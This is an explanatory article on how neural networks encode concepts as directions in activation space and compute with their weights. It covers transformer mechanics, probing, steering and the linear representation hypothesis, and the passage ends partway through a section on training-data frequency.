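# How trained neural networks encode concepts in vectors and compute with their weights

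## Background: activations, weights and the implementation level

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the function gives useful outputs, which for a language model means good predictions of the next piece of text. Nobody chooses the individual weights. When the trained network runs, it multiplies and adds numbers in a series of layers, and each layer produces lists of numbers called activations. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

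Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour in terms of its activations and weights. Part of the work is to study implementation, which means how the activations encode a concept such as "this text is in French" and how the weights act on it.

### Marr's three levels

The term "implementation level" comes from the study of vision. In his book *Vision* (1982), David Marr argued that fully understanding any information-processing device takes three kinds of description, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the device does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should come to the same total as paying for them together, and a refund should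 cancel a purchase. Together, these rules define addition. The algorithmic level covers a representation and a procedure, such as Arabic numerals and the schoolbook rule of adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The implementation level covers how the algorithm is physically realised. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and Marr also mentions a machine built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that runs the standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

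Marr also pointed out that any representation makes some information easy to get at and other information harder to get at, which matters a good deal for networks. For example, decimal notation makes it easy to see that a number is a power of ten but hard to see that it is a power of two, while binary notation does the reverse.

Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, point out that these are levels of analysis and have nothing to do with size. An implementation-level account names the parts of a mechanism and the operations those parts perform. For a trained network, researchers first have to decide what counts as a part, and they disagree. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put artificial neurons and circuits (groups of connected components that do a job together) at the implementation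 level. So do Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, who describe the network as a "virtual substrate", the counterpart of brain tissue. A LessWrong post, *three levels for large language model cognition*, places circuits at the algorithmic level instead. It reserves the implementation level for processors and memory chips, where a typical explanation concerns the rounding error from storing one third in a finite number of bits.

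An earlier version of the scheme removes most of this disagreement. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) has four levels, including one for the particular mechanisms that carry out an algorithm and another for the hardware that realises those mechanisms. Weights and activations belong to the mechanism level, while graphics chips belong to the hardware level. Moving a trained network to another maker's chips leaves its weights and activations almost unchanged, so the chips explain very little about what one network has learned that another has not. When interpretability researchers study implementation, they mostly mean the mechanisms, which they describe with activation vectors and weight matrices.

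*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) divides the field differently, into semantic and algorithmic interpretation. Semantic interpretation identifies the properties a network represents and uses, and algorithmic interpretation identifies the operations it performs on those representations. Suppose a model is given the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". A semantic result might be that the model represents the last fragment as part of a surname. An algorithmic result, which researchers have established, is that models can complete such a name by finding the earlier "Durs" and predicting whatever followed it. The implementation question is then which pattern of numbers encodes "the fragment before this one was Durs", and which matrices read that pattern and move it to where the model needs it.

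### Vectors, rows and columns

A vector is an ordered list of numbers. A list of two numbers marks a point on a plane, or an arrow from the origin to that point, and a list of several thousand does the same in a space with several thousand dimensions. An activation vector is the list that a network computes at one layer for one input position, and the space it lies in is an embedding space. A direction is where an arrow points, regardless of its length.

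The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 1) and (1, −1), it is 3 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 2. It is positive when the vectors point in roughly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in roughly opposite directions. It therefore measures how far one vector extends along another.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying a matrix by a vector means taking the dot product of each row with that vector. For example, if the activation vector x is (3, 1) and the matrix W₁ has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1), the first row gives 2 and the second gives 4. Researchers say that each row "reads" a direction. Here the first row computes the difference between the two numbers in x, and the second computes their sum.

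The network then applies a simple function called a nonlinearity to each number separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. Here it changes nothing, since 2 and 4 are both positive. Each resulting number is the activation of one neuron.

A second matrix, W₂, turns the two neuron activations back into a change to x. Say its columns are (0, 2) and (1, 0). The product is the first column times the first activation plus the second column times the second:

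2 × (0, 2) + 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 4)

Each column "writes" a direction, with a strength that its neuron sets. If the numbers in the input are swapped to (1, 3), the first row gives −2, which ReLU turns into 0, so the first column contributes nothing. The second row still gives 4, so the result is (4, 0). Without the nonlinearity, negative values would not switch neurons off, and the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix.

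Suppose that in this tiny network the difference between the two numbers is large for French text and negative for English. "Is in French" is then a feature, meaning a property of the input whose value the network represents, and (1, −1) is a read direction for it. Its write direction is the vector that an earlier layer added to the activation when the text was French. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, instead uses "feature" for the geometric structure inside the network that corresponds to a concept. It requires that the structure predict the concept and have a causal effect on behaviour connected with the concept.

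### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which mostly repeat the operations above. A transformer starts by cutting text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces them with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291 (Keller and Eisenmann, *Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026).

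When a model processes the token "bat" in a sentence that began with "baseball", it looks up the column for "bat" in its embedding matrix and uses it as the token's initial vector. This vector is the same in every sentence, so it may carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment.

From here on the position of "bat" has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer takes the current vector as input, computes something from it and adds the result back. With h for the vector, one layer does this:

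h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 96 such layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) emphasize that, because each layer adds its output to the stream, the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the sum of everything earlier layers wrote. The stream itself computes nothing, but it carries information between layers. What one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

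The attention step is the only one that moves information between positions. It has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers, while the residual stream can have thousands. The head takes the dot product of the query at "bat" with the key at "bat" and at each earlier position, and divides each result by the square root of the number of entries in the query. A softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the resulting weights are positive and sum to one. Scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. The head uses these weights to average the values, so if "baseball" gets most of the weight, the average comes mostly from the value at "baseball". A fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts that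 average into a vector as long as the residual stream's, and the head adds it to the stream at "bat". This can shift the vector there toward the sporting sense of the word and away from the animal. The product of the query and key matrices, called the QK matrix, describes where a head attends, and the product of the value and output matrices, called the OV matrix, describes what it copies.

The MLP layer works on each position alone, and it is the two-matrix example at scale:

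MLP(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here σ is the nonlinearity, and b₁ and b₂ are fixed vectors of learned offsets. An MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes the dot product of the layer's input with its row of W₁ and adds a multiple of its column of W₂ to the layer's output.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at "bat" by an unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the vector with each row is a score for that token coming next, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can only embed a token and unembed it. At best, it reproduces how often one token follows another. Larger models keep this direct path, and it tends to handle pairs that grammar does not explain, such as "Obama"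 after "Barack".

Real models also rescale the residual stream before each step, an operation called layer normalisation, which researchers can mostly fold into the neighbouring matrices. Newer models change the heads and MLPs too. Barez and colleagues describe how Llama 3 shares keys and values among groups of heads and uses a gated version of the MLP, and how DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLPs into many "experts". The heads and MLPs in these models still read from and write to the residual stream.

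### Intervening on activations

Because a network is a program, a researcher can stop it halfway, change some numbers and let it continue. One such change, ablation, removes a component's contribution. In the example with x = (3, 1), setting the first neuron to zero changes the output from (4, 4) to (4, 0), removing the (0, 4) that the neuron contributed. Zero can be a poor choice because later parts of the network may depend on a component's usual activity as a kind of constant. Davies and Khakzar therefore prefer mean ablation, which replaces the component's activity with its average over a reference set of inputs.

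Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the value it had on another input. On (5, 1) the first neuron's activation is 4. Patching that value into the run on (3, 1) gives 4 × (0, 2) + 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 8), and the change in the output is due to this neuron alone. In a language model, the same method can transfer a behaviour from one input to another. Davies and Khakzar describe recording the output of the name-completing circuit while the model reads "Petunia Durs" and inserting it while the model reads "Thus, the argument must be val". If the circuit does what researchers suppose, the prediction should change from "id" to "ley".

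Both methods show that a component matters to an output, but not what the component does or whether other parts would have worked equally well. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a neuron or a circuit without explaining how it works.

### Every number visible, few of them readable

Researchers have better access to the workings of a neural network than physicists or biologists have to the systems they study. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) observe that measurements on a network are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can intervene anywhere to any precision. They conclude that we already know essentially everything, formally, about the implementation level. This is true of the arithmetic, but knowing the arithmetic doesn't tell us which of several billion multiplications have to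 do with French. They also say that the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally neither its neurons nor its parameters.

Researchers first looked for concepts in individual neurons, and early work on image networks found some that responded to recognisable things. Other neurons responded to a mixture, such as an often-cited one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A neuron like this, which responds strongly to two or more distinct concepts, is called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues use a stricter definition, which also requires that changing the neuron's activation affects behaviour connected with each concept. Larger units do not solve the problem. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that attention heads are polysemantic too, and that some representations may extend over several layers.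 The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

Work from 2026 suggests that the case against neurons was overstated. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about a hundred MLP neurons were enough to control subject-verb agreement in a model. They also found that circuits of neurons were as compact as those built with sparse autoencoders, which are trained to rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds that many features of transcoders, trained substitutes for MLP layers that are meant to be more readable than the originals, track one neuron each. Cammarata suggests that much polysemanticity is only apparent and results from a neuron generalising repeatedly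 across related patterns, a proposal that motivates *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

Still, Arora and colleagues' result does not show that neurons have single meanings, because a small set of neurons can control a behaviour even if each of them also does something else on other text. The same comparison of transcoders and neurons also found many interpretable concepts that no single neuron represents. Neurons with one meaning are possible, however. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model whose MLPs allow only a few neurons to be active at a time, and most of its neurons are easy to label. But that model was built to have interpretable neurons, and the paper also uses it to trace how compression produces polysemantic ones.

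Elhage and colleagues' account of the residual stream shows why single weights are harder to interpret than single neurons. If the whole residual stream is rotated, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it is rotated to match, nearly every entry in those matrices changes but the model's outputs stay exactly the same. The neurons inside an MLP layer can't be rotated this way because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately, which gives at least some reason to treat them as natural units. That reason doesn't extend to a weight connecting the 512th number of the residual stream to some neuron, because the 512th number is only one arbitrary axis of a space in which the directions carry the meaning.

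## How a direction can encode a concept

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that directions in embedding space carry meaning. Evidence for it goes back to word embeddings in 2013, but the name caught on only after *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) stated that neural networks represent features of their input as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted five papers that used the name through 2022 and 447 in 2025 alone. These papers use the name for at least four different claims, and evidence for one claim is often poor evidence for another.

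### Four claims with one name

The oldest claim is about offsets. Take pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen", and subtract the first vector from the second. If every pair gives roughly the same vector v, then v represents the difference:

h(queen) − h(king) ≈ h(woman) − h(man) ≈ v

Analogy tests check whether a relation between words corresponds to a consistent offset between their vectors. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", the tester computes h(woman) − h(man) + h(king) and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the result. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on the angle between them.) GloVe, a set of word embeddings from 2014, scored about 75% on early analogy tests. On BATS, a larger set of analogies from 2016, it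 scored below 30%, as Lee and colleagues recount. The offsets were therefore consistent for some relations, but the early scores did not generalize to a wider range of relations.

Another claim is that a linear probe can read the feature. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a feature from activation vectors. A linear one takes the dot product of the activation with a learned vector w and adds a constant:

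w · h + b ≈ value of the feature

The claim behind steering is about editing. If a researcher adds a vector to the activation while the network runs, the output should change as though the feature had changed, for example from English to French:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength of the edit.

Finally, there is a claim about the whole activation, which is that it is a sum of write directions aᵢ, each multiplied by the value zᵢ of its feature:

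h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

Sparse autoencoders assume roughly that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) use "linear representation" only for this property, and say that features have "linear accessibility" when a linear probe can read them. They prove that features can be linearly represented even when only a nonlinear procedure can recover them.

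### Read directions and write directions

If an activation is a sum, it is easy to see why one feature needs two directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, cat and happy. To put numbers on it, let the write direction for cat be (1, 0) and the one for happy be (0.6, 0.8). A text with two units of cat and one of happy then has the activation

2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

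To get the amount of cat back, take the dot product of the vector with cat's read direction, (1, −0.75), which gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. Happy doesn't affect the result because this read direction is at right angles to happy's write direction (1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0). Likewise, happy's read direction, (0, 1.25), is at right angles to cat's write direction and gives 1 for happy. Using cat's write direction to read the amount of cat would give 2.6, which is too high, because happy's write direction points partly along cat's and some happiness counts as cat.

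With more features, the reading of feature i is the sum, over every feature j, of zⱼ times the dot product of read direction i with write direction j. This dot product should be 1 when j = i and close to 0 otherwise. The other features' contribution to the reading is called interference. The write directions of different features don't have to be at right angles, and a feature's read direction doesn't have to lie near its own write direction.

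Garg and colleagues construct an extreme case. They start with unit vectors that are nearly at right angles, one per feature, and use each as both the read and the write direction of its feature. They then add three times a shared unit vector to every write direction, and three times a different one to every read direction. The two shared vectors are nearly at right angles to each other and to all the original vectors. The additions hardly change the dot products between read and write directions, so the features remain readable if the overlaps are small enough. But any two write directions now have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, while a feature's read and write directions have one of about 0.1. A feature's read and write directions have to coincide only if both have lengths close to 1.

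A sparse autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting a feature and another for reconstructing the activation from it. People have wondered which set holds the feature's "true" direction. On this account both do, the first for reading the feature and the second for writing it.

### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how offsets, probes and edits are related. They treat a concept as something that can vary on its own, and they specify it by counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of words that differ only in that concept. For male⇒female, the pairs include "king" and "queen", and "man" and "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Male⇒female and English⇒French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"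 all exist, but English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not.

The theory uses two spaces. One contains the vector λ that the model computes for a context at its last layer. The other contains the unembedding vectors γ, which are the rows of the unembedding matrix. The final softmax divides by the same total for every word, so the total cancels when we compare two words:

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

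Therefore, if the differences for all pairs of a concept point the same way, their common direction is a read direction. Its dot product with λ gives the log odds of "queen" over "king", up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. If French text were disproportionately about men, a probe trained to detect French could also pick up some of the signal for gender. The direction from word pairs avoids this problem.

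Write directions come from pairs of contexts, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The two contexts must give different odds for the concept and the same odds for every concept separable from it. Park and colleagues prove that a write direction has a positive dot product with its own read direction and a dot product of zero with the read directions of separable concepts. Adding the write direction from this pair to λ therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" but doesn't change the odds of "King" over "king". The cat and happy example worked because it met the same condition.

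Suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find, so the paper computes write directions from read directions. It replaces the dot product u · v with u · Mv, where M is a matrix chosen to make this product zero for the read directions of any two separable concepts. The paper calls this a causal inner product and proves that multiplying a concept's read direction by M gives its write direction. In the cat and happy example, M has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). It turns the read directions (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25) into the write directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8).

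Nobody can list all the concepts in a real model, so M has to be estimated. Park and colleagues assume that knowing a random vocabulary word is French gives you almost no information about its gender, and similarly for other separable concepts. From this they derive a family of candidates for M and use the simplest, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. (A covariance matrix records how much each entry varies and how much the entries vary together.) They acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing this candidate over the others.

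They tested the theory on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, a language model from 2023. For every concept except thing⇒part, the word pairs aligned with the concept's direction much better than randomly chosen pairs did. A French⇒Spanish direction, computed from single words, also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the male⇒female direction did not. Adding a concept's write direction also changed the model's predictions. After "Long live the", the model's top prediction was "king", but with the male⇒female write direction added at a strength of 0.3, the top five were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women".

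The paper also reports that most pairs of concepts are nearly at right angles under the causal inner product, but this is much weaker evidence. A LessWrong post, *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, points out that random vectors in n dimensions have cosine similarities that average zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. For Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions, that is about 0.02. Multiplying by the inverse covariance makes near-orthogonality even more likely. The post found the same geometry for categories filled with random objects, and even with an untrained unembedding matrix. Joy and sadness were also roughly at right angles, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. The objection doesn't apply to the paper's other results, since the alignment test already used random word pairs as its baseline and the edits don't depend on the angles between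 concepts.

The same post notes that the method works only for concepts that a pair of single tokens can express, and it is unclear which pair would express sycophancy or truthfulness. Even "king" and "queen" differ in more than gender, since they also start with different letters.

A more serious limit is that the theory covers only the last layer. The derivation depends on the softmax that directly follows that layer, and Park and colleagues say they do not address intermediate layers. Most work on probes and steering is about intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues find that the experimental evidence for linear directions is usually strongest there. They list this mismatch as an open problem.

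### The Othello board

The best-known test of whether a probe can read a feature uses Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them between their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, yet the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

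Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, while the best nonlinear probe was wrong 1.7% of the time. They concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear way.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same model but labeled each disc "mine" (the current player's) or "yours" (the opponent's) instead of black or white. Across the layers, their linear probes were right 62.2% to 75.0% of the time for black, white and empty, and 90.9% to 99.6% of the time for mine, yours and empty.

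The labels matter because the players take turns. A black disc is "mine" on one move and "yours" on the next. A direction for black would therefore have to reverse with every move, but a linear probe has only one fixed direction. A nonlinear probe can recover the disc's color by combining whether it is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. To flip a disc, they added the probe's direction for the new owner to the residual stream at each layer, then compared the model's predictions with the moves legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly fewer than the 0.12 from the more elaborate edits of Li and colleagues.

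A feature can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the board was also linearly readable in a one-layer Othello model, but editing the board representation showed that the model did not use it to choose moves. A four-layer model did use it. Even in the eight-layer model, the board doesn't fully explain how the model chooses moves. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, possibly because simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty.

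### Steering by adding a vector

The Othello edits wrote with a probe's own direction, which is a read direction. This worked very well there, but it doesn't always. In the cat and happy example, adding cat's read direction (1, −0.75) to an activation adds 1.56 units of cat and removes 0.94 units of happy. Adding cat's write direction (1, 0) adds one unit of cat and leaves happy unchanged.

A common way to get a steering vector for a concept such as cat is to subtract the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. If happiness is equally common in texts with and without cats, its contribution cancels out and the difference points along cat's write direction. A good probe has to detect cats even though happiness varies from text to text, so it tilts away from the happy direction and toward cat's read direction.

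Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured this in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They used a family of directions with one adjustable number λ (unrelated to the context vector above):

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference between the two averages, Σ is the covariance within each group of texts and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. A very large λ gives the plain difference of averages, and a smaller λ corrects more for variation within the groups, as a probe should. Stronger edits disturb unrelated predictions more, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at strengths that had the same effect on neutral sentences.

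For truthfulness and sentiment, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of averages than those that worked best for probing, in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept tested. Exactly which direction steers best is less clear. For sentiment, a direction partway along the family had a 27–56% stronger effect than the difference of averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

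Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, call adding a probe vector to an activation a "type mismatch", because a probe turns a vector into a number, whereas a steering vector is a displacement. The two are interchangeable only if the ordinary dot product is the right one for the space. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the activation into the average of all the unembedding vectors, weighted by each word's probability, then adds the probe vector and converts the result back. They prove that, among all edits that produce a given probe reading, this one changes the output probabilities least, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. For the context "He is my", an ideal edit toward female would move probability from "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" unchanged. In their illustration, plain addition shifts probability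 toward "friend" instead.

Dual steering needs a softmax right after the edit, so it too works only at the last layer. *FishBack* (2026) extends the geometry to earlier layers by calculating how a small change there would alter the final vector.

Sometimes steering fails with every direction tried. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction to make models answer more questions correctly, including probe weights and the difference between averages. None consistently changed the success rate, though the evaluations were small and could have missed a modest effect.

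### Which changes of coordinates matter

A model's activations could have had different coordinates without changing what the model does. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a claim about representations has to specify which changes of coordinates merely redescribe the same representation.

For example, suppose we double the first coordinate in the cat and happy case. The activation (2.6, 0.8) becomes (5.2, 0.8), and cat's write direction becomes (2, 0). To get the same reading, we have to halve the first coordinate of cat's read direction, changing it from (1, −0.75) to (0.5, −0.75). The reading is then still 2.6 − 0.6 = 2. In general, if a matrix A transforms the activations, write directions become Av and read directions become A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Doubling the first coordinate also raises the cosine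 similarity between the write directions for cat and happy from 0.6 to 0.83, so the angle between them depends on the coordinates we use.

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the changes they survive:

| Change of coordinates | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible matrix, plus a shift | Constant offsets, readability by a linear probe with a constant term, sums of feature vectors, the dimension of a subspace |
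| Rotation or reflection with one overall scale factor, plus a shift | All of these, and also angles and cosine similarities between directions |
| Rotation or reflection, plus a shift | All of these, and also lengths, distances and the size of a steering edit |

The basic claims about linear representation don't depend on angles or lengths, but much of the usual evidence for them does. Yao and colleagues give the example of an influential 2024 study of refusal by Arditi and others. The study estimated one vector from a difference of averages and added it to activations, where its length matters. It also used the same vector to remove the part of each activation along it, where only the direction matters. Both edits worked, but they support slightly different claims about what "the refusal direction" is.

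The architecture already permits some changes, so researchers can't always choose which to allow. In ordinary attention, doubling the first entry of every query and halving the first entry of every key leaves every attention score the same. But it changes the angles between keys, so Yao and colleagues conclude that such an angle gives no information about the function the model computes. They point to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys whose cosine similarity is too high. Two models with identical outputs could discard different tokens under that rule.

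Angles and lengths are more likely to be meaningful in the residual stream. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) notes that layers add their outputs to the stream and that RMSNorm, a common form of layer normalisation, rescales vectors by their ordinary length. These operations give the zero vector and ordinary lengths a special role. Stretching one coordinate of the stream would change the effect of the normalisation, but rotating the stream generally would not.

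### Strong and weak forms

Versions of the hypothesis also differ in how many features they cover. In 2024, Lewis Smith distinguished a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are linear directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is easy to refute, and researchers have found counterexamples, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the hypothesis more loosely, as covering "all or the vast majority" of features, so a few such counterexamples would not refute it.

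The weak form says only that some features are represented linearly. Examples such as the Othello board already support it, but no counterexample can refute it, because finding a feature that isn't represented linearly doesn't rule out others that are. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that whether the hypothesis is true in general is not a well-defined question. They want each claim to name one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. The feature counts as linearly represented if, for some matrix W and constant b, Wh + b predicts it from the layer's activation vector h with an average error over the dataset below a stated tolerance.

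A feature can be linearly readable without the model using it. Showing that the model uses it requires an edit to the feature that changes the output in the expected way. In the one-layer Othello model, the feature is linearly readable, but editing it does not change the output as expected.

Naming the feature that a direction encodes is hard because the same name can refer to different things. One study of "gender" tests whether a direction turns "king" into "queen", while another measures gender bias in a sentence about a nurse. A result for one doesn't carry over to the other, nor does a result for one model carry over to its successor. Results also differ between relations within a model. Lee and colleagues cite work on GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found a linear representation for the relation between a country and its capital, but none for that between a company and its CEO.

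## Why training produces linear directions

A language model is trained to lower its loss, which measures the model's errors using only the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss includes no term for directions. Some explanations for linear structure start from the statistics of text, and others start from gradient descent, the procedure that lowers the loss by changing the weights in small steps.

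### From word counts to equal offsets

The oldest explanation concerns word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn only from how often words appear near each other. Let P(i, j) be the probability that words i and j appear in the same short window of text, and let P(i) and P(j) be the probabilities of each word alone. The pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two words is

PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

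It is zero if the words appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Training gives each word a vector u such that dot products approximate the PMI:

u(i) · u(j) ≈ PMI(i, j)

Now take any third word χ and write p(χ | king) for the probability of finding χ near "king". Subtracting the PMI of χ with "queen" from its PMI with "king" cancels P(χ) and leaves

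u(χ) · (u(king) − u(queen)) = log [p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen)]

The same holds for "man" and "woman". The crucial assumption is that the two ratios match for every χ:

p(χ | king) / p(χ | queen) = p(χ | man) / p(χ | woman)

For example, "he" might be four times as common near "king" as near "queen", and also four times as common near "man" as near "woman". "Throne" is much rarer near "man" than near "king", but that doesn't matter as long as it is equally rare near "woman". If the ratios match, the two dot products are equal, so

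u(χ) · [(u(king) − u(queen)) − (u(man) − u(woman))] = 0

The vector in square brackets is therefore at right angles to every word vector. If the word vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the two differences must be equal.

In practice the ratios match only roughly, and embeddings have too few dimensions to reproduce every PMI value. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) derives the linear relation with explicit error terms.

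The argument so far doesn't explain why the ratios match. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) propose that each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or female, and that each attribute independently affects which words appear nearby. P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) is then a product with one factor per attribute, and its logarithm is a sum with one term per attribute. Switching a word from male to female changes only the gender term. This change depends on the gender of χ but not on whether the word is royal, so the ratios match exactly.

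This model explains why, on Wikipedia text, embeddings built from the logarithm completed analogies more accurately than embeddings built from the raw ratio. It also explains why analogies still work after researchers delete the co-occurrences of the paired words, such as "king" with "queen", from the corpus. Gender affects how those words co-occur with much of the rest of the vocabulary, so most of the signal remains.

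### Next-token prediction and gradient descent

A language model predicts one token from everything before it, so the argument about windows of text doesn't apply directly. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) instead use a simplified model of language in which contexts and tokens express binary concepts. The context "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines that the next word is royal but not its gender, while the next token fixes the value of every concept. The predictor has a vector f for each context and a vector g for each token, and a softmax turns their dot products into probabilities.

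One of their results is close to the ratio argument. Suppose that, in each context that leaves gender open, the odds of male over female don't depend on the other concepts. Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with each of those contexts, so they agree in the part of the space that the contexts span. The condition holds if concepts are independent, but that is a strong assumption for real text.

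Their main result does not rely on it, and uses contexts that do determine the next word's gender. In a context that calls for a female word, the probability of "king" should be zero. A softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training can always lower the loss slightly by lengthening the vectors. Earlier work on classifiers had shown that gradient descent then converges on the direction that separates the two classes by the widest margin.

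For example, suppose female contexts have the vector (1, 1) and male contexts have (−1, 1). The difference g(queen) − g(king) must have a positive dot product with (1, 1) and a negative one with (−1, 1). Both (2, 1) and (2, −1) meet these conditions, but from either one gradient descent keeps increasing the first number and shrinks the second toward zero, so the difference turns toward (1, 0). The difference g(woman) − g(man) must separate the same contexts, so it also turns toward (1, 0).

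That version holds the context vectors fixed. If training adjusts them too, and all the relevant vectors start out equally long and at right angles to each other, the differences between context vectors also align with the differences between token vectors. The read and write directions for gender then coincide, whereas they were different in the cat and happy example.

The assumptions are strong. Every combination of concepts has its own token, which reveals all of them. Each context has a freely adjustable vector instead of one computed by layers. The gradient descent theorems also apply only to the part of the loss from contexts that determine the concept's value.

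Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with three to seven concepts whose dependencies they chose at random. The differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. They then tested LLaMA-2 7B on French and Spanish versions of the same sentences. The average difference between the versions aligned better with the French⇒Spanish direction computed from single words than with the directions for unrelated concepts, but less closely than in the simulations.

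### How often a fact has to appear

Models represent some relations linearly and not others, which is odd if gradient descent favors linear structure for every concept. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in the training data of GPT-J and two OLMo models, with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters.

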